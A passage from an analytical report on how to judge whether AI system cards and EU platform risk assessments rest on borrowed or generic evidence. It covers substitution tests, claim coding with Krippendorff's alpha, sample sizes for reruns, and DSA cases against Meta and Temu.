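| 3.8 Flash may hallucinate | None | None | True of almost any model |
| It is 5.4 points worse than its predecessor on safety across languages | Automated tests during development | Not stated | False of 3.7 Flash, which improved by 0.48 points |
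| Testers looking beyond Google's strict policies found no egregious concerns | Manual red teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) | Not stated | Google made the same claim about 3.7 Flash |
| 3.7 Flash reached no tracked or critical level | Tests of 3.7 Flash | Build not stated; results published in August 2026 | Already about another model |
| 3.8 Flash shows no material increase in the framework's domains | "Our assessments", with no description | Not stated | Google made the same claim about 3.5 and 3.6 Flash |
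| 3.8 Flash is unlikely to reach any tracked or critical level | An inference from the two claims above | None | True of any model that meets both conditions |

The substitution test correctly classifies the sentence about hallucinations as boilerplate and the multilingual result as specific to 3.8 Flash. It is less reliable for the red teaming claim. Google's testers may have examined both models thoroughly and found nothing egregious in either, in which case the repeated sentence is a real result each time. The test also doesn't measure relevance. A sentence about the model's price would pass because it would be false of most other models, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model is safe.

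An evaluator should therefore ask for evidence when a sentence still fits after the substitution, but should not conclude that none exists. In this card, the claim that 3.8 Flash shows no material increase most needs evidence, because it is the only link between the old tests and the new model.

### Making the coding reliable

Two people who code the same card may disagree, especially about mixed claims. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise their safety frameworks, shows how to deal with this. Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies and coded 710 commitments, using a written codebook that defined each decision. For instance, a change to a commitment was material if it altered its scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result.

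Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn of each material change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. The account might identify the change and its direction (announced), name only the general type of commitment (partly announced), or not mention it (silent). Because the middle category is a matter of judgement, Zhu reports two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

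lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Eight of the 12 pairs came with a published account of the revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 unannounced. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is therefore 64%, and the lenient rate is 30%. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

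Some of these changes affect borrowing directly. In a footnote added to the second version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that models it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This generally allows OpenAI to rely on its verdict on the earlier model, but it did not mention the footnote in any of the 12 items in its changelog.

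In another case, Google DeepMind's framework became more generic. It had defined one threshold for AI research as a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, from 2020–2024 rates. The next version referred only to "historical rates", although Google announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Under the strict rate, 70% of weakened commitments were changed silently, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

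The rates depend on the unit of counting, and a rate of borrowing would too. When Zhu grouped the commitments by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

To check the coding, Zhu used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between coders with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters when most items belong in one category. In one blind check of disputed cases, the coders agreed on 93% of decisions about whether a change was material, but alpha was only 0.43. Nearly all the changes were material, so the coders would often have agreed by chance. The same could happen with a system card in which almost every claim comes from tests of the new model.

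A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually. Three repeat runs agreed closely with one another, but less well with Zhu's decisions on whether a company had announced a change. Zhu reexamined all 249 rows with a disagreement and had new copies of the model code them again without seeing the earlier answers. These two steps changed 125 of the announcement codes, mostly from silent to partly announced.

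Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed well on whether a change was material (alphas of 0.94 and 1.00). They agreed less on whether it was announced, partly announced or silent (alphas of 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff considers the minimum for tentative conclusions). The disagreement was mostly over whether a change was announced or partly announced. It had little effect on the overall result, since their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

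The main weakness, which Zhu acknowledges, is that no other person coded the documents independently. Zhu wrote the codebook, had a hypothesis about the result and settled the disagreements. The AI coders were all Claude models, and Anthropic's own framework accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. Models from other companies might have made the same decisions, but the study didn't test any.

An evaluator can have human reviewers independently code the claims in a system card. Reuel and colleagues had two reviewers separately code 730 recommendations from 52 papers on AI evaluation, and their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.916 to 0.964 for categories that allowed several labels. Agreement would likely be lower for system cards, because deciding whether a claim is borrowed is probably harder than sorting recommendations by type.

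Evaluators can still copy most of Zhu's method. They would write the rules before coding, attach an exact quotation to every decision and have a second person code a sample without seeing the first coder's answers. They could also report a strict rate that counts mixed claims as borrowed and a lenient one that doesn't, like the 50% and 40% for the 3.8 Flash card.

### Raw samples and reruns

All these methods depend on what the developer has written, and a developer can now use a language model to produce specific but empty prose with almost no effort. Here is an invented example: "In October 2026, eight virologists in Boston and Geneva spent 300 hours testing the model, and 93% of sessions met our quality standards." The sentence has a date, two places and a percentage, and it might not resemble anything in the previous card, but it leaves out whether the model helped anyone make a virus.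 Claim coding would catch this omission because the coder has to write down the result, though it would not catch a made-up result.

The accounting measures don't address invented details either. Hope and colleagues assume that companies can withhold specific information but can't give false or misleading information. In controlled experiments, *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* found that more specific wording about the causes of a risk made people more willing to invest, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. If AI evaluators rewarded specificity by itself, developers would have an incentive to add details whether or not they supported the claim.

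Evaluators can get past the prose by asking for raw samples, meaning the actual inputs and outputs from a test. Finding rare failures takes many more than the five per evaluation that the EU Code requires. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of something that happens at rate p, an evaluator needs n samples, where:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a failure that occurs in 5% of answers, n is 59, and for one that occurs in 1%, it is 299. The evaluator should choose the samples from the full log, because a developer could leave out the worst ones. Each sample should come with the build's identifier, the date and any instructions the developer gave the model. The evaluator can use these details to spot results from an older model, such as the quotation from Opus 4.6.

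A dishonest developer could fabricate transcripts too, so the strongest check is to run the test again. This is rarely possible from public information, because published results usually leave out basic settings. Reuel and colleagues compared cases where a developer and an outside organisation had reported the same test. The outside organisations had filled in 16.6% of the fields for these settings, and the developers had filled in none. For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs in their collection, only one party had reported a score, so readers had no second score to compare it with. To repeat a test, an evaluator will usually have to ask the developer for the settings first.

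An evaluator can't rerun every test, and a random sample can miss errors. If four of a report's 40 test results are wrong, an evaluator who reruns five at random has only about a 43% chance of picking any of the wrong ones. Random checks are still a deterrent if the developer doesn't know in advance which tests the evaluator will choose. But an evaluator who has already coded the claims can do better by rerunning the tests behind the decisive claims. For 3.8 Flash, that would mean running quick biology and cyber tests on both 3.7 and 3.8 Flash with the same settings, to see whether the newer model really shows no material increase.

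The evaluator also has to allow for chance. If a model scores about 60% on a test of 200 questions, two runs on separate sets of questions can differ by almost 10 percentage points. With 2,000 questions, the margin is about 3 points. A small rerun can therefore reveal a badly wrong score, but not whether one model is slightly more capable than another. Using the same questions for both models usually makes the comparison more precise.

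Some tests, such as weeks of probing by virologists, are too expensive to repeat, so the evaluator has to rely on transcripts and interviews with the testers. When the evaluator can rerun a test, doing so helps even if they never learn how the developer got its original score. If the developer had copied that score from an older model without disclosing it, the evaluator would now have one from the new model to replace it.

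## What does platform regulation show about generic risk assessments?

The EU has required large online platforms to assess their own risks every year since 2023, so regulators and outside reviewers have more experience with generic assessments from platforms than from AI companies. Reviewers found that two reports by one company were nearly identical. In 2026 the European Commission fined another company €200 million, partly because it had relied on general information about its industry.

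### The duties under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including social networks, search engines, app stores and marketplaces. Every year, each service has to assess the systemic risks that come from its design, operation and use, in four areas:

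- illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression
- harm to elections, public debate and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being

*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) points out that the assessment has to cover harms a platform can foresee as well as harms already happening. The platform must consider how severe and probable each risk is, and how systems such as its recommender (the software that chooses what each user sees) affect that risk. It then has to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks.

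An independent auditor checks whether the platform has complied with the Act. Within three months of receiving the audit report, the platform must publish it along with its own assessment.

Platforms must do an extra assessment before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement* (Sullivan, 2025) reports that Meta gave the Commission one about its plan to replace fact-checking with notes written by users. These extra assessments are the closest equivalent to an AI developer's Model Report, because the company must finish them before launch. The yearly reports, which reviewers have studied most, mainly concern services that have been running for years.

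### Two nearly identical reports

Nineteen platforms and search engines began publishing their first reports in late November 2024. *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes in the Risk Assessment and Mitigation Measures* (Reich and Calabrese, 2025) reviewed what six services had written about elections and public debate. It found that Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although people use the two services differently. Facebook users mostly share public posts and links and take part in groups. Instagram is more visual, has younger users, and gives creators and celebrities more influence. Meta gave these differences little attention in the Instagram report.

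The copying continued in later years. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, a review by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), quotes a passage from each of Meta's 2025 reports on how content moderation can harm users. Both passages list the same six problems in the same order, from removing posts that broke no rule to "the inherent difficulty in balancing freedom of expression and safety concerns". Apart from the name of the service, they differ only in the position of an apostrophe. The list would apply equally to TikTok or YouTube, so it contains almost no information about either of Meta's services.

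Meta did not give the two services identical risk ratings, however. Watolla compares the ratings for three kinds of illegal content in the 2024 reports, where a higher number means a greater risk:

| Illegal content | Facebook, before safeguards | Instagram, before safeguards | Facebook, after safeguards | Instagram, after safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
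| Hate speech | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Two of the six pairs of ratings differ, so Meta apparently judged the services separately on at least some points. As with the stale notes in Google's Flash cards, copied text doesn't prove that the company also copied the assessment behind it. But Reich and Calabrese found little information on the benchmarks Meta used to rate severity, so readers can't tell why Meta rated the risk of child abuse material lower on Instagram.

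Some overlap is reasonable because Meta applies many of the same policies and systems to both services. Google handled the same problem by covering several services in one report. It described shared practices in a general part, then assessed Google Search, YouTube and its other services individually. This helps readers see which material is shared and whether there is enough evidence about each service.

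### Missing evidence about design and safeguards

Most platforms did not have two reports to compare, but reviewers found generic material in their assessments too. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls the first round an important step towards transparency, but finds that platforms concentrated on what users post and gave too little attention to how the service itself might cause harm.

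Snap, for example, wrote seven pages on physical and mental well-being, mostly about harmful content. It did not consider how harm might come partly from its own features, such as disappearing messages, a map of users' locations, and a tool that can recommend adults to minors as contacts. A general study of harmful content could have supported much of this discussion, but only Snap could report what its recommendation tool was doing.

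TikTok may have left relevant evidence out of its assessment. It presented a tool for limiting daily screen time as a safeguard, but neither the assessment nor the audit addressed whether the tool worked. Documents released in American litigation show that TikTok's internal teams expected such tools to do little about harmful use by minors. YouTube did consider how its design might lead to addictive behaviour in children, but did not report whether its own time limits helped.

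Platforms also reused material for different risks. Reich and Calabrese thought TikTok had done this with its work on disinformation, which it cited under both elections and public security. The same work can help with both, but TikTok would need to show that the work reduces each risk.

Figures were sometimes no better as evidence than prose. X described its measures against illegal content as "robust and proactive" and supported this with data on one label it uses to reduce the reach of posts. Users appealed about 2% of these labels, and X overturned 1% of those appeals. X concluded that the labels were about 99% accurate. For every 10,000 labelled posts, that would mean 200 appeals and two reversals, so X's figure doesn't cover the other 9,800 posts. It also can't measure how much illegal content X failed to find.

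ECNL raises a similar question about TikTok, which reported that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. In the first half of 2025, TikTok reinstated about 1.3 million of the roughly 3 million items whose removal users had challenged, or 43%. These figures can both be correct. Suppose TikTok removes 1,000 posts and is wrong about 20 of them. If users challenge 15 of the wrong removals and 20 of the correct ones, 43% of challenges will succeed even though 98% of removals were right. The challenged removals may also include some made by human moderators. But TikTok's risk assessment didn't explain the difference, so readers couldn't tell whether the high reversal rate indicated a serious problem.

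An AI developer could make either mistake when it reports on filters. A low rate of successful user complaints is weak evidence that few dangerous requests got through, because someone who gets help with a weapon is unlikely to complain.

### The second round

Platforms published their next set of reports in November 2025. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, assessed them on four benchmarks, again looking only at elections and public debate:

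1. whether the platform analyses its own design as a source of risk
2. whether it considers public debate broadly, including harm outside election periods
3. whether it gives enough data for outsiders to judge its safeguards
4. whether it describes the responsible teams and shows how outside advice changed its decisions

The possible ratings were very weak, weak, limited, strong and very strong.

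| Company or service | Design | Public debate | Safeguards | Teams and outside advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google (Search and YouTube) | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

No company was rated strong on any benchmark, and none was rated better than weak on safeguards. Platforms listed many measures but didn't say how serious a problem had been beforehand, how much it had changed, or why they had chosen one measure over another. The two organisations again found the Facebook and Instagram reports nearly identical.

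The companies differed in some ways. LinkedIn considered whether its design might worsen harm, but mostly concluded that its professional focus reduced the risk. X was clearer than other platforms about the danger that people might stop speaking freely. TikTok described its recommender system better than the others did, but disclosed no negative findings about it.

ECNL's review examined three rounds of risk assessment reports, from 2023 to 2025, for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Each report was more than 100 pages long. The later ones were easier to read, and every service except YouTube added a section on fundamental rights. But ECNL found no meaningful improvement in content. TikTok, for example, rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" without explaining which rights were most at risk or how it had reached that rating. X described a system of risk tiers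 without giving the criteria for each tier.

Facebook referred readers to Meta's wider work on human rights without summarising the relevant results or explaining which findings applied to its service in the EU. Readers had to look elsewhere for the evidence, as they did with the references in the Gemini 3.8 Flash card.

These reviewers are advocacy and research organisations that want platforms to disclose more, and another reader might rate some reports higher. Their ratings also don't measure how well platforms protect people, because a company may have good safeguards and describe them badly. However, anyone can check most of their examples against the published reports.

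### An overview that does not trace its sources

Regulators can also produce generic documents. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, must publish a yearly overview of the most prominent and recurrent risks and best practices for reducing them. Its first overview drew on platforms' reports and work by researchers and civil society.

Watolla criticises the Board for not showing which sources support which claims. For instance, the Board wrote that several platforms and civil society organisations had reported risks concerning public figures, without naming the platforms or organisations. Readers therefore can't tell whether the problem is common to all large platforms or appears mainly on social networks, or whether an independent study confirmed what platforms had reported about themselves.

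The lack of attribution matters more if companies use the overview as evidence. The overview could repeat one platform's unsupported claim, which could then appear in another platform's assessment as if it were an independent finding. The reviews don't show that this has happened, but it would be hard to rule out without a link from each claim to its source.

Watolla is less convincing when she argues that the Board's overview covered only risks that had already caused harm. She quotes the Board's statement that it "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", which seems to mean the opposite.

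The Board also said it was not giving guidance or judging whether platforms had complied with the law. This weakens some of the criticism, since a summary has a more modest purpose than an investigation. But *From First to Second Iteration* warns that platforms may take a neutral summary as a sign that small procedural improvements are enough. It also finds that the Board largely adopted platforms' own account of their risks, in which bad actors misuse a neutral service.

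### Why companies wrote such general reports

Companies had little guidance when they wrote the first assessments. The DSA does not clearly define systemic risk, a term from financial regulation for the risk that one bank's failure could threaten the whole system. Industry and civil society both asked the Commission for guidance on conducting the assessments. It declined to provide any beyond the text of the Act, though in April 2024 it issued guidance on reducing risks to elections.

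There is a case for leaving companies some freedom. Reich and Calabrese think the lack of a fixed format may have brought out problems that a rigid template would have missed. Sullivan, who runs the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, a group of technology companies, warns that overly detailed guidance could make the most expensive forms of compliance standard for everyone. All three also see a need for more consistency. In the first rounds, even the rating scales were hard to compare, since a low number marked the most serious category on X (Tier 1) but the least serious on Meta's scale.

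Publication gave companies another reason to be vague. Sullivan notes that they wrote for European regulators but knew that foreign governments, litigants and campaigners would also read the reports. Their lawyers therefore had reason to publish no more than the law required. X, for example, blacked out an entire table showing how often it acted on content in each EU language. The DSA lets companies remove from the public version confidential information and details that could endanger security, but the Commission can still see the full report.

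These explanations are most persuasive for the first round. They don't explain as well why Meta still used the same list for Facebook and Instagram in 2025, after several rounds of practice and public criticism. Protecting a trade secret may require a company to leave out details, but not to describe two services in the same words.

### What auditors could judge

The DSA's independent audits should have been a check on these assessments. Auditors normally measure a company against criteria set by someone else, but the Commission hadn't set any for risk assessments. According to Sullivan, companies often had to define what the Act required of them, and the auditors then agreed to those requirements and checked whether the companies met them.

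The audit results were hard to compare. Wikipedia was the only service whose audit had no negative conclusions, but its auditor wrote that the problems with Wikipedia's compliance with its duty to reduce risks might have justified one if the Commission had established how to conduct these audits. An auditor using a different approach might have failed Wikipedia on the same evidence.

Most auditors, though not X's, also declined to judge risk assessments that the Commission was already investigating, so the audits contained relatively little about the assessments that worried the Commission most. Auditors had more success with duties that were easier to verify, such as including all the required information in a transparency report.

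### The Temu fine

The Commission's early enforcement also focused on matters that were easier to prove. Its first preliminary findings against X, in July 2024, concerned verified accounts, advertising records and researchers' access to data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for these transparency failures, not for a poor risk assessment.

The European Commission fined the Chinese marketplace Temu on 28 May 2026. The Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives three main criticisms of Temu's 2024 risk assessment. Temu had relied on general information about the risks of online shopping instead of specific evidence about its own service. It had seriously underestimated how often customers were likely to come across illegal products. It had also not properly assessed how its recommendations and its payments to influencers could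 spread those products further.

Besides examining the wording of the report, the Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products from Temu. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys had problems such as excessive levels of chemicals or parts that could choke a child. Data from customs and product safety authorities also showed high rates of illegal products in the categories tested.

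The press release doesn't give the percentages or the number of products tested, so it can't show how large Temu's underestimate was. The results also cover only selected categories. But they address the main weakness of Temu's assessment, because they are evidence about Temu itself.

Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, reports that Temu disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. The company said the case concerned its first assessment and didn't reflect its current systems. Temu was new to the process, but consumer groups were already raising problems specific to it in 2024. BEUC, which represents 45 such groups, filed formal complaints against the company that May.

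The Temu decision is the closest precedent for a case about borrowed evidence in an AI report. The Commission objected to Temu using information about its whole industry instead of specific evidence, but didn't rule that a company may never use such information. It also found other serious faults, so the decision doesn't establish what the penalty would be for a generic assessment whose conclusions turned out to be right.

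In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to fix the problem. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu will carry out a risk analysis tailored to its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work. It has four months to produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, published on 17 November, separately criticises the measures themselves, including weak content moderation and ineffective product checks. A better risk assessment would help Temu choose better measures, but the company also has to carry them out.

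### The cases against Meta

Two preliminary findings against Meta show that a company can also use too little outside evidence. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (April 2026) concerns children under 13, whom Meta's terms exclude from Facebook and Instagram. Meta's assessment conflicted with evidence from across the EU that roughly 10–12% of children under 13 used one or both services. Meta also seems to have disregarded research showing that younger children are more vulnerable to the services' potential harms.

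The Commission called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary" and said that Meta must evaluate which risks arise on its services in the EU. Evidence from outside a company can still be specific to its service, as it was in the outside studies that provided evidence about Meta's own users and that Meta should have considered.

The second case concerns scam advertisements. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission criticises Meta for not sufficiently assessing tactics that scammers repeatedly use, such as making a fake video or image of a public figure who appears to have profited from an investment. The Commission also says that Meta had identified the risk in its first four yearly reports for both services, and that the risk had stayed largely the same. It treats this as evidence that Meta failed to learn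 from experience.

Tracking the risk from year to year is more informative here than comparing the wording of the assessments, because a company could rewrite its section on scams every year without reducing scams.

Meta can still reply to both findings, and the Commission may change its view before it makes a decision.

### The British approach

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the regulator, Ofcom, publishes general evidence in the form of risk profiles, which link types of service and features, such as livestreaming or direct messages, to particular kinds of harm. A service must take account of the relevant profiles when it assesses the risks from its own users, features and algorithms.

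Ofcom's guidance also distinguishes between core evidence, which every service should consider, and further evidence that larger or riskier services may need. The core evidence includes the risk profiles and users' complaints, and the further evidence includes product tests and independent research. A small forum can therefore rely fairly heavily on what Ofcom already knows about similar services, while a large social network has to gather more evidence itself.

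An estimated 100,000 services had to complete an assessment by 16 March 2025, while 20 companies were then preparing theirs under the DSA's strictest rules. Expecting original research from all 100,000 services would be unrealistic. Sullivan contrasted Ofcom's lengthy guidance with the Commission's approach and expected companies to use the British guidance in their EU assessments too.

The British system makes clear that general information is the starting point for an assessment. A company can still copy the relevant profile and add little about itself, so someone has to read the assessments and check the evidence.

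### Lessons for AI model reports

The clearest lesson comes from the Temu case, in which the Commission tested the product as well as arguing about the quality of the report. The EU's AI Office can do something similar because it has the power to run its own evaluations. If a developer claims on general grounds that a new model is weak at biology, the Office could check the claim with a few biology tests.

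But AI risks are harder to measure this way. A charger either passes a safety test or fails it, and buying enough chargers gives a fair idea of how often customers get a bad one. Testing a model on biology questions, however many, can't show how likely a terrorist is to succeed with its help. The Office might therefore be able to prove that a developer underestimated a model's abilities, but not that the developer underestimated the risk.

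Platforms and AI developers also have different evidence. By the time Meta wrote its 2025 reports, it had years of data on what people did on Facebook and Instagram, so it had little excuse for describing the two platforms in general terms. A new AI model has no such history, so its developer has to rely on older models for evidence about how the public is likely to use it. But the developer can test the new model's abilities and safeguards before release. Missing test results are therefore harder to excuse in a Model Report than missing data on use. A few months after release, the developer also has data on use, and an updated report should include it.

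Publishing the reports made outside criticism much better. Because both versions were public, reviewers could discover that Meta had written nearly the same report twice. Most EU Model Reports are not public, so only the AI Office may be able to notice when two of them are nearly the same.

Confidentiality may let companies be more candid, though. Reich and Calabrese understood that the platforms' public reports were very close to what the Commission had received. If so, a company that wrote cautiously for the public also gave the regulator a cautious document. AI developers can write separately for the Office and describe a weakness without explaining it to attackers. They may still not be more candid, since a company may also be careful about what it admits to a regulator that can fine it.

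If the Office publishes its own overview of AI risks, it could avoid the Board's problem by recording the source of every claim. The public version might have to leave out a developer's name for security reasons, but it could still state whether a finding came from one company's description of its own model, from several companies, or from an independent test. Developers who later cited the overview would then know what kind of evidence they were borrowing.

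The platforms' experience also suggests that better-structured reports don't necessarily contain better evidence. Over three years, most of the reports ECNL studied gained a section on fundamental rights but still lacked the data to support it. The EU Code may produce better evidence because it calls for test results and samples from developers, which the Commission never specified for platforms. The DSA record therefore illustrates the risk of requiring only headings and descriptions, but it can't show how companies respond to more specific requirements.

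Outside evaluators can partly avoid the difficulty with the audits. An auditor who has to decide whether a company obeyed the law may reasonably withhold a conclusion while the Commission investigates the same question. An evaluator who measures how often a filter fails doesn't have to make that legal judgement, so they can report the result even during an investigation. But someone still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable, and evaluators can't settle that by running more tests.

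Slow enforcement is a bigger problem for AI than for platforms. The Commission opened its case against Temu in October 2024 and fined the company 19 months later, and Temu's interim assessment isn't due until early 2027. Temu ran the same marketplace throughout, whereas Google published model cards for five main Flash models in less than nine months. At the pace of the Temu case, a decision about one model's report could arrive after the developer had replaced the model several times. The decision would still be useful if the developer had kept using the same argument for the later models.
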